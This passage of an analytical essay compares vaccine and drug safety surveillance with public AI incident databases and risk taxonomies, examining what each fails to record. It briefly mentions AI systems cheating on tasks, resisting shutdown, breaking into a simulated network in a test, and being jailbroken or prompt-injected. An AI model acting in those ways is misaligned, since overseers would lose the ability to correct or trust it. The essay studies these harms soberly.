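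An early sign came from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in 2000. In the trial, 0.4% of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

The decisive evidence came from a trial that gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo to see whether the drug would prevent growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005) that 46 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other events caused by clots, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people a year, and the difference became apparent only after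 about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

Applied to a million users, those rates would mean about 15,000 such events a year instead of 7,800. The 7,200 extra events would be a public health disaster, but each would look like one of the other 7,800. Even if doctors had reported all 15,000, no one could have detected the excess from the reports without also knowing how many people were taking the drug and how many events to expect among similar people.

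### When voluntary reports are enough

| | RotaShield | Johnson & Johnson | Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | One case per 4,670 to 9,474 infants | Fewer than one reported case per million doses at the pause | About 7 extra events per 1,000 people a year |
| How soon it appeared | Mostly within a week | 6 to 13 days | Difference apparent after about 18 months |
| How common the illness is otherwise | Uncommon | Extremely rare | Common |
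| First action to stop or pause use | After about 10 months | After about 6 weeks | After more than 5 years |
| Evidence behind that action | 15 reports and two small searches | 6 reports | A placebo-controlled trial |

The rarest harm was detected fastest and the most common one slowest, so passive surveillance does not always miss rare events. Voluntary reports can reveal a very rare harm if it is severe enough for someone to report, is distinctive enough to stand out from ordinary illness, and appears soon enough for people to connect it with its cause.

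Detection in the vaccine cases also depended on repetition. The clots were rare per dose, but with millions of doses they happened several times within weeks, to different people in different places. A reporting system also needs people and agencies who can still report a harm and respond to it afterward. Doctors, relatives and two federal agencies could do so after each case, and the agencies could act while the number of victims was small.

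A chatbot failure that injures one user in a million could come to light in the same way, if it has a recognisable pattern and somebody suspects the chatbot. A failure that kills thousands of people the first time it happens would certainly be noticed, but no earlier, smaller cases would have given warning. An AI system that slightly raised the rate of some common misfortune, such as poor medical decisions or lost jobs, would resemble Vioxx, because the total harm could be very large without any single case looking unusual.

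### What publicity does to the count

Reports to VAERS rose sharply after the CDC published its warning about RotaShield, from 15 by early July 1999 to 121 by the end of the year. Zhou and colleagues note that all of the infants had received the vaccine before 17 July, so the increase did not come from continued use. Doctors and parents were reporting cases that they might not otherwise have reported, including some from months earlier, an effect epidemiologists call stimulated reporting.

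Publicity can raise the share of cases that are reported. Miller and colleagues estimated that VAERS received 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the 2009 swine flu vaccine, but only 13% to 27% after the other six vaccines they examined. They suggest that a campaign to encourage reporting during the pandemic may explain the difference.

The same effect makes trends hard to interpret. Reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination rose from 23 in the 1991–92 season to 40 the next season and 80 the season after. The rise prompted a study, described by Zhou and colleagues, which found that vaccination was associated with slightly more than one extra case per million people. But the risk did not increase between the last two seasons, even though reports doubled.

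People also report illnesses that have nothing to do with the vaccine. Infants have several vaccination visits in their first year, and Iskander and colleagues calculate that any event in that year has a one in 122 chance of falling within 24 hours of a visit by coincidence. When the FDA and the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reviewed 206 deaths reported to VAERS in 1990 and 1991, they attributed only one to a vaccine. VAERS deliberately accepts such reports because its managers would rather investigate false alarms than miss a real harm. The raw count of reports is therefore an unreliable measure of the number of injuries, and may be too high or too low.

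### Searching records with known denominators

The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which began in 1990, provides data that voluntary reports lack on how many people were vaccinated and how often a condition occurs without the vaccine. It links vaccination records to the diagnoses of people enrolled in several large health care organisations. Because it includes people who stayed well and people who were not vaccinated, researchers can compare rates of illness directly.

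The FDA's counterpart is Sentinel. In 2007, after the Vioxx affair, Congress ordered the agency to build an active system, with a target of 100 million patients' records by 2012. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same program. The program might count the people who received a certain vaccine and how many of them had a bowel obstruction within three weeks. The organisations run it on their own computers and mostly send back totals, so the FDA gets a numerator and a denominator without collecting everyone's medical files.

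During Sentinel's pilot phase, researchers used it to study the rotavirus vaccines that replaced RotaShield. Live Science's *Rotavirus Vaccine Linked to Serious Intestinal Disorder in Infants* reported that, among 1.2 million doses of RotaTeq, the most common of these vaccines, they found about one extra case of intussusception per 65,000 doses. That is roughly a tenth of RotaShield's risk or less. The Vaccine Safety Datalink recorded eight cases within a week of a RotaTeq dose, 1.1 times the expected number, but six after the rival vaccine Rotarix, 8.4 times the expected number, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk*.

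Record searches are especially useful for harms like that of Vioxx, which are hard to distinguish from common illnesses. In a 2005 study of 1.4 million Kaiser Permanente patients who had taken painkillers, David Graham of the FDA and colleagues found that serious heart disease was about 1.6 times as likely among people taking Vioxx as among people taking celecoxib, a similar drug. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than a trial, because the patients given each drug may have differed in heart health beforehand, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they know about.

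An active system may be too small to catch the very rarest harms. The Vaccine Safety Datalink covers about 3% of Americans, according to *Meningococcal Vaccination* (2020), a set of CDC recommendations. If its members had received 3% of the Johnson & Johnson doses, they would have had on average 0.18 of the six clot cases that led to the pause, and about an 84% chance of having none. VAERS missed a much larger share of cases, but it could receive reports from anywhere in the country. A record search also needs a definition of the illness to count, and for the clots that definition came from doctors who had seen something odd and reported it.

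## Public AI incident databases and the harms they record

Anyone can report a suspected vaccine injury in the United States to VAERS, but AI has no official equivalent that covers all kinds of harm. The closest substitutes are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, two public collections drawn mostly from news reports. The OECD acknowledges on its overview page, *AI Incidents*, that incidents in the media are probably only a small subset of the total.

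### How the databases gather entries

McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. He modeled it on aviation, which became safer as the industry archived and studied its accidents.

Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. By the spring of 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, though some run keyword searches or look for coverage in other languages. A human editor then decides whether the article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1697.

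The OECD's monitor is almost fully automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the most common label. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,533 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in the spring.

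The monitor has more than ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but it doesn't record ten times as many harms. Over a third of its entries in the spring were hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, so a lawsuit or investigation that makes the news months later tends to become a separate entry. Some entries are trend stories that describe no particular event.

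The AI Incident Database tends to combine similar events. A chatbot or image generator can fail in the same way thousands of times, and editors can't write up each failure. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) therefore introduced the "variant", a repeat of a known incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harm. Editors can file variants under the original incident, so a single entry may represent one event or many.

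### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out the database's current rules, defines an incident as an alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and in which an AI system played an important causal role. Editors check that a specific event occurred, that an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, that there was harm or a credible near harm, and that the evidence is adequate.

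The database's "near harm" category covers less than the term "near miss." An event counts if a robot behaves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This excludes many trivial events, but also cases in which only the last safeguard prevented a disaster.

The guide normally excludes forecasts, failures that occur only in tests, and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. By 2022 the editors had a backlog of such reports. One described how small changes to a street sign could fool image-recognition software. McGregor and colleagues did not count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. At least nine others concerned facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were holding these back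 until they learned of a Palestinian the system had misidentified.

The solution was a second category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The idea came from computer security, where specialists catalogue a weakness in a program separately from any break-in that exploits it, so that nobody has to wait for a break-in before fixing the weakness.

The database therefore records unrealised dangers as issues, separately from incidents. If researchers showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, their report would be an issue until someone tried to use the model that way. Until then, a count of incidents would leave it out.

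The OECD lists hazards alongside incidents, so at least one incident database includes possible future catastrophes. But the hazards are an odd mixture. On 1 December 2026 they included a British regulator's warning that AI could undermine the encryption banks rely on, a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that asset values could fall by up to $500 trillion, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The database labels all three as hazards and gives no probabilities. Another entry that day combined real cyberattacks on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and the software classified it as an incident. The list can alert readers to a danger, but the number of hazards mostly reflects what journalists chose to write about.

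### The six filters

Once a harm has happened, it must still pass the six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe, and different harms fail at different points.

To be recorded, a harm must first be detected. Someone turned down by a biased credit-scoring program sees only the rejection and can't compare their score with those of similar applicants. Someone must then recognise that AI was responsible. An Australian patient who found that her medical record falsely mentioned psychedelic mushrooms could suspect the AI transcription tool because her doctor had asked permission to use it. Otherwise, she might have blamed the doctor.

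Someone must then record the harm, and the record must survive. A lender may replace a faulty program before anyone documents what was wrong with it. The fourth filter is disclosure, which requires the record to reach someone willing to report it. Companies have legal reasons to keep quiet, and governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism.

An incident enters the database only if contributors or software notice a report of it. In the spring of 2026, the editor Daniel Atherton came across stories about AI-generated videos in Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries added to the database between May and July concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that such clusters do not show where harm is most frequent. His search, a small example of active surveillance, suggests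 that newspapers in many other countries have reported similar cases that the database has not recorded.

The last filter is scope. A chatbot's dangerous answer may reach the editors and still not qualify, because the user ignored it.

The table gives invented probabilities for two harms. Multiplying down each column gives the chance that a harm enters the database.

| Filter | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit score |
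|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 20% |
| Attribution | 95% | 10% |
| Recording | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 5% |
| Capture | 95% | 30% |
| Scope | 100% | 90% |
| All six | about 86% | about 1 in 7,400 |

With these numbers, one crash would probably add about as many entries to the database as 6,000 unfair credit scores. A law that raised disclosure of the credit scores from 5% to 100% would make each one 20 times as likely to be recorded, but the chance would still be only about one in 370. Most victims would still not know that they had been harmed, or what had harmed them.

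Mengesha and colleagues expect a harm to be recorded easily if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously connected to AI, especially if the victim speaks English and has the means to complain. They expect databases to miss slow or widely spread harms, particularly among poor people in places that foreign journalists seldom cover. The mix of entries therefore reflects what the news covers. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributes the many deepfake scams in its intake to their prominence in reporting.

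Most catastrophes would pass the filters once they had happened. The entries added between May and July include a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. Another concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Although the earthquake killed more than 50,000 people, that entry was added three years later, probably because a missing warning is harder to notice than a crash.

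The early signs of a catastrophe are more likely to go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't announce what they are doing and that failed attacks go unreported. If ten groups tried to use AI to build a weapon and gave up, the database might well include none of their attempts.

### Estimating harm from chatbot conversations

For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues avoided most of the filters by starting from the number of users. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. Their estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

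OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to every chatbot. They also used OpenAI's published comparisons of its models to estimate that ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were inadequate about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The monthly figures add up to the totals mentioned earlier of 2.4 million failing conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

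The yearly totals hide a reversal, which becomes visible when the same assumptions are applied to the first and last months:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American chatbot users a week | 34 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm a week | about 51,000 | about 365,000 |
| Share with an inadequate reply | 60% | 8% |
| Failing conversations a week | about 31,000 | about 29,000 |

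On these figures, failing conversations peaked in July 2025, just before OpenAI released a better model, and had returned to roughly their starting level by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

The totals may also be too high. OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations it described as challenging, and a chatbot probably fails less often in ordinary ones.

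A single entry in the AI Incident Database can stand for one conversation or for thousands, so dividing the 4 million conversations by the 12 matching entries does not give a reliable multiplication factor. Using a language model, the researchers estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, almost all of them from two entries. One of those two summarised OpenAI's announcement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so a company found much of the harm recorded in the database by searching its own logs.

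Entries in the OECD's monitor are no more uniform. A search for the same harm found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

This approach requires an analyst to define the harm in advance by stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. Mengesha and colleagues accept that the method will not identify new ways for AI to cause harm. They also interviewed 42 AI risk professionals. Those who model threats or test AI systems for safety were among the least likely to find the method practical, because the capabilities and release dates of new models determine what they work on.

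### Checking the database against California's crash reports

The number of entries might show whether a harm is spreading, stable or in decline, even if it can't show how common the harm is. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with six phases adapted from epidemiology. A type of harm begins with no recorded occurrences, then occurs rarely, and may then expand rapidly. It can become endemic, meaning common and persistent, with or without effective safeguards. In the last phase, safeguards keep it rare.

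Self-driving cars offered an unusual chance to check the results, because California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. Abraham and colleagues used fixed rules to assign a phase to each month, first from the AI Incident Database and then from California's collision reports. The two sources overlapped for 85 months.

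The phases agreed in 15.3% of those months. Some agreement would occur by luck, and given how often each phase appeared in each source, luck alone would produce 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the maximum possible:

**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here the phases matched in about 13 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

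Much of the problem was a lack of data. The database had no more than four self-driving incidents in any month and none in 54% of months, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to California. Delays in news coverage don't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series forward or back by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation. The database also didn't show three shifts that appeared in California's reports, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

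The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. Its self-driving incidents include crashes of human-supervised Teslas and some events outside California, so the two sources cover somewhat different vehicles. California's collision counts also rise when companies drive more, so they don't measure danger directly. For the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents in the database was flat and the number per million miles seemed to fall, although the decline could easily have been due to chance. Still, self-driving cars are among the AI systems that journalists watch most closely, so if the database can't track their phases, it is unlikely to do better with harms that get less attention.

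Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who know the technology should assign the phases, using the statistics as one source of evidence. To demonstrate this, they set aside the California data and read the news reports in the database. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the first for its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's departure from the market after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. They argue that these events mark the period of greatest risk. But they had already analysed California's reports, so they may have known what to look for. A better test would use experts who had never seen them.

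### Deepfakes and expert judgement

No authority counts deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. Abraham and colleagues therefore approximated exposure with the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also used Google searches to adjust for public attention.

After these adjustments, the 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 fell into two periods, with a low level until March 2022 and a higher one for the next 43 months. The unadjusted count did not surge until 2023, so the method seems to have detected the change about a year before it was obvious from the count.

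The result held when the researchers varied their settings, but every version relied on the bookmarks, which don't show how often people use the programs or for what. The result also can't be checked against anything like California's crash reports. Mengesha and colleagues were more cautious about deepfake scams and judged the trend unclassifiable.

Expert judgement affected the deepfake result too. Under the rules they used for cars, Abraham and colleagues would have labelled the second period "endemic and mitigated", but they chose "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. Experts can also judge whether anyone is able to respond. Uber suspended its self-driving operations immediately after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, but no company could recall the deepfake programs, which thousands of people had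 copied before any regulator took an interest.

People can give expert statements more weight than the evidence supports. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason for experts to make such statements more carefully.

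They also suggest that responding to fast-growing types of incident could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, since serious incidents may follow milder ones. That would not help with a danger whose first occurrence is a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues propose that governments use the phases to decide where to spend their resources, and that harms with rare or no recorded occurrences may need only "passive horizon scanning". They caution in their own definition that a lack of recorded occurrences is not evidence of absence. But a government that followed the proposal would give the least attention to threats that had not yet happened, unless it had another way to judge how severe they might be.

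### Why companies rarely report their own incidents

The companies that build and operate AI systems could fill many of the gaps, because they have the logs and the engineers to interpret them. McGregor hoped they would share their incidents, but after eight years few do.

He blames liability. To win damages in an American injury case, a victim usually has to prove that harm occurred. A company's own incident report may contain that proof, and the victim's lawyers can demand the report through legal discovery, so a company that writes an honest account of a failure may be helping its opponents in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

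Companies collect complaints, bug reports and user flags, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". He advises them to investigate incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That might make products safer, but it would not make the public record more complete. He advises governments to start with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments already have arrangements for sharing data about software flaws. Laws that require AI developers to report incidents cover only the most serious cases.

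Publicly traded American companies must disclose, in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether these filings cover the harms that AI has caused. They combined 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the two described above, and used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk.

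For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether each filing mentioned the relevant type of risk.

| Was the type of risk disclosed? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The test was lenient because a general warning that a company's AI might produce inaccurate results counted as disclosure of any later incident of that type, even if the company never mentioned the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

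Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. For example, in November 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of harm in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention a risk of that type in any filing before or after.

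Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference comes from who can make the company pay. A crash leads to lawsuits and recalls, which matter to investors, while damage to a country's press harms everyone a little and gives few people a legal claim. This explanation is an inference, because they could observe only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, but it fits how the law defines an important risk.

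The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added more warnings about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Harms to society were the exception, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024.

A company filing, unlike an incident database, can warn of something that has never happened. Cyberattacks and weapons were among the better-covered types of risk, with at most 42% of such incidents undisclosed. Companies' lawyers therefore write about some dangers that could lead to catastrophe, though usually in general terms.

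The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was involved in more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Its incidents come from databases that depend on the news, so it can't reveal harms that both journalists and companies missed. It can test a company's warnings only against harms that have occurred, and two of the 24 types of risk had no matched incidents to compare with the filings.

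## Threat lists drawn from incidents and lists drawn from expert analysis

Researchers who build a threat list from incidents collect reports, label each one with what went wrong, and merge similar labels into categories. They decide what to leave out at every step, and the list also misses harms that never reached a database. Other lists start from published expert analysis and can include harms that haven't happened yet.

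### From reports to categories

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) made a threat list for systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a similar public collection, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's automated monitor because each incident had to be a single event that a person had reviewed.

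The researchers took their first labels from earlier taxonomies and revised them as they read the incident reports. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they settled it. They could assign each incident up to two harms and any number of causes. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, they labelled the incident as though the advice had been wrong and the owner had suffered badly.

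The finished list has 41 harms and 14 causes. Malicious use was a cause in 198 incidents, or about 40%. One harm missing from the earlier taxonomies was AI-written material overwhelming people who had to read submissions, which had led several magazines to close their online forms. Incidents can therefore reveal threats that experts have overlooked.

Relying on incidents can also remove threats from a list. If a harm in the starting set matched none of the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues left it out of their published taxonomy and kept it only in a separate codebook. That suited their purpose of describing "existing" risks, those that have already caused real-world harm. They accept that some work on existential risks is essential. But a company that used the published taxonomy as a checklist would not see the harms that had no matching incidents.

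Labels for causes are less reliable than labels for harms, because news reports seldom explain what went wrong inside a system. The AI Incident Database tried to fill this gap with official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

### Where demonstrations count as cases

Some lists include attacks that researchers carried out to show they were possible. An early example is Google DeepMind's *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which covers 191 cases collected from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. It includes only deliberate misuse, not accidents or malfunctions.

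In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a system's ordinary abilities, often to impersonate someone. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves. The dataset records attack tactics 30 times, 28 of them in research demonstrations. The other two involved a tool that lets artists spoil their images for AI training and a chatbot without the usual content restrictions.

Without the demonstrations, seven of the nine attack tactics would have had no cases. These seven include jailbreaking, which bypasses a model's safeguards, and prompt injection, which manipulates the instructions a model receives. Marchal and colleagues suspected that real attacks were happening without publicity, so deleting them from the list would have been a mistake.

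MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, makes the distinction explicit in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It labels each case study an incident or an exercise. The incidents include a tax fraud in China in which criminals fooled a facial recognition system, and the exercises include an attack by MITRE's own testers on a commercial face identification service. ATLAS also grades attack techniques by whether they have worked in research, in a realistic demonstration or in a real attack. The list can therefore include unproven threats and still show readers which ones they are.

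Researchers can add threats to a list by demonstrating them, but only when the demonstration is safe. For example, a security team can break into its own chatbot, but nobody can safely start a pandemic to show that a model could help cause one.

### A list compiled from published frameworks

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from other people's frameworks. Its compilers searched the academic literature for classifications of AI risk, asked experts for more, and copied out the risks each document described. They sorted these into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and later into 24 subdomains. The collection passed 1,700 risks with its fourth version, according to the *Repository Update* (2025), and Allmendinger and colleagues put the total at 1,725 from 74 frameworks.

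Risks enter the repository from publications, so it can include threats that have never occurred. It also includes some that would be hard to recognise if they did. One entry concerns the "demonstrated ability of anonymous actors to accumulate resources online" and gives Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, as an example. It is unclear what event would confirm or refute that risk. The number of entries on a topic is also a poor guide to its likelihood, because authors borrow from one another and ten entries may come from a single argument.

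*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the repository with 869 entries in the AI Incident Database and with developers' warnings about their own models. The warnings came from model cards, the pages that describe each model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's placeholder text unchanged. The remaining sections mentioned risks 37,401 times, often in words copied from another card.

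The researchers used a language model to sort the warnings and incidents into the repository's seven domains. When they tested it on the repository's own entries, it matched the human labels 83% of the time. For four of the domains, the shares were:

| | Model cards | Research frameworks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
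| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers warned mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of their warnings, 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% of warnings, 24% of incidents).

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook fraud and manipulation, which account for 15% of incidents. This is the opposite of the usual complaint about threat lists, because the neglected harm is a common one. The gap for developers is large enough to be persuasive, but the evidence about researchers is weaker because a framework needs only one entry for fraud, while each reported scam can count as a separate incident.

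Rao and colleagues interpret the gaps between the researchers' list and the incidents in ways that may be correct but don't follow from the percentages. They call it a blind spot when researchers list less of a harm than the incidents contain, but foresight when researchers list more, as with social and economic damage. Their reason for crediting foresight is that such damage is slow and seldom makes the news.

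### Categories with many incidents and categories with almost none

Incidents are unevenly distributed across the repository's categories in a breakdown on the AI Incident Database website. Of the 988 incidents it covers, 193 are classed under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 115 under unfair discrimination. The total suggests that the breakdown dates from about the spring of 2025.

The website gives counts for only the five largest subdomains, but subtracting these from the domain totals shows that few incidents remain for some of the others. Of the 283 incidents of malicious use, 193 involve fraud and 84 involve large-scale disinformation and surveillance, which leaves six for "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Of the 261 incidents of AI system failure, 253 involve systems that worked badly. The other eight are divided among four subdomains: AI pursuing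 its own goals, AI with dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and the welfare of AI systems.

Experts write about these threats far more often. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted how many papers on human–computer interaction and related fields mentioned each risk, and compared them with reports by US state committees. The last column below adds the incident counts.

| | Papers that mention it | Committee reports that mention it | Incidents |
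|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% | 219 (22%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% | 6 (0.6%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | none | at most 8 (0.8%) |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a paper can mention many risks while each incident is assigned only one domain, but the order is still informative. The state committees could discuss any danger, yet their priorities were closer to the incident record than to the research papers. Incident databases are therefore not the only reason that rare catastrophes get little attention. Legislators may concentrate on harms that voters have already experienced, whatever list they start from.

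Biological weapons have no count of their own because their subdomain also covers malicious software and autonomous weapons, so all six incidents could concern something else. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would make the category look well documented without adding any evidence about biological weapons. Loss of control has a similar problem. A program that cheats on a task and one that resists shutdown could both count as AI pursuing its own goals, although the consequences would be very different.

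Incident counts have not become more even across categories as the database has grown. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives figures for 1,498 incidents from the database. Malicious use had doubled to 567 incidents, while discrimination and toxic content had risen only from 219 to 243. Most malicious use was fraud, which accounted for 329 of 426 such incidents in one version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. A company that set its priorities by the number of incidents would have shifted further toward preventing scams.

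That could be the right decision for a bank or a social network. The counts show which harms are often in the news, and many of those harms are serious. But the counts don't measure how bad the worst event in a category could be.

### Threats that cannot become incidents

Some threats on expert lists are absent from incident records because they are conditions rather than events. The repository, for example, includes competitive pressure among AI developers and governments' failure to keep up. Either might contribute to a disaster, but a news report would describe the disaster itself.

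*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can analyse policy, lists seven ways in which weak governance could let AI dangers grow and checks for them in 26 reports from the AI Incident Database. Three appeared, including poor enforcement and the uncontrolled spread of open models. The four that did not appear included rivalry between states and society's growing dependence on AI. Because the sample was small, one that appeared in none of the 26 reports could still be present in up to about 11% of all reports, by the rule of three. A larger sample might not help much, because rivalry lasts for years and has no specific date.

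Slow harms are also missing, because the databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires the event to be sudden. If people gradually lose the ability to think critically because they rely on chatbots, no single day's loss will count as an incident. The databases could therefore have no entry for this harm even if it were widespread and well measured by other means.

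Incident-based lists also exclude warnings. For *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched hundreds of millions of news articles for AI incidents. They counted a report as an event only if it identified who was involved, the type of incident and the AI system that played a part, and gave a time or a place. They put articles that discussed a risk without these details into a separate group. The rule makes sense for matching reports of the same event, but it excludes a biologist's warning about next year's models, however well argued.

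Dangers that a developer catches before release are also rare in the record. Of the 988 incidents, only 22 arose before the system was in use.

### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

The most extreme gap in a historical record comes from events that would have killed everyone who might have kept the record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) analysed this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. "Anthropic" refers to the conditions observers need to exist.

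Suppose that a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in the past and that, if it happened, it had a probability Q of destroying all potential observers. Observers survive with probability 1 − PQ. The probability that the catastrophe happened and they survived it is P(1 − Q). Among surviving observers, the share who find the catastrophe in their past is therefore:

**P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ)**

If survivors treat this share as the probability of the catastrophe, their estimate is too low. Dividing the true probability P by the estimate gives the size of the error:

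**underestimation factor = (1 − PQ) ÷ (1 − Q)**

Imagine 1,000 planets where a catastrophe has a 20% chance of striking (P) and a 90% chance of destroying the observers if it does (Q). It strikes 200 planets and destroys the observers on 180 of them. That leaves 820 planets with observers, and on 20 of these the catastrophe appears in the historical record. The survivors would estimate its probability at 20 ÷ 820, or about 2.4%, which is too low by a factor of 8.2.

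The error depends heavily on Q, the probability that the catastrophe destroys the observers. If Q is only 1%, the error factor falls to about 1.01. If the catastrophe always destroys them, no survivor finds such a catastrophe in the record, and the factor has no upper limit.

This differs from ordinary under-reporting. If the catastrophe had destroyed 90% of the records but spared the observers, 20 of 1,000 planets would have a record of it, and observers could correct their estimate by multiplying it by 10. They might also recover some of the lost cases by searching. But the catastrophe killed the observers on 180 planets, and no search can add those planets to the survivors' data.

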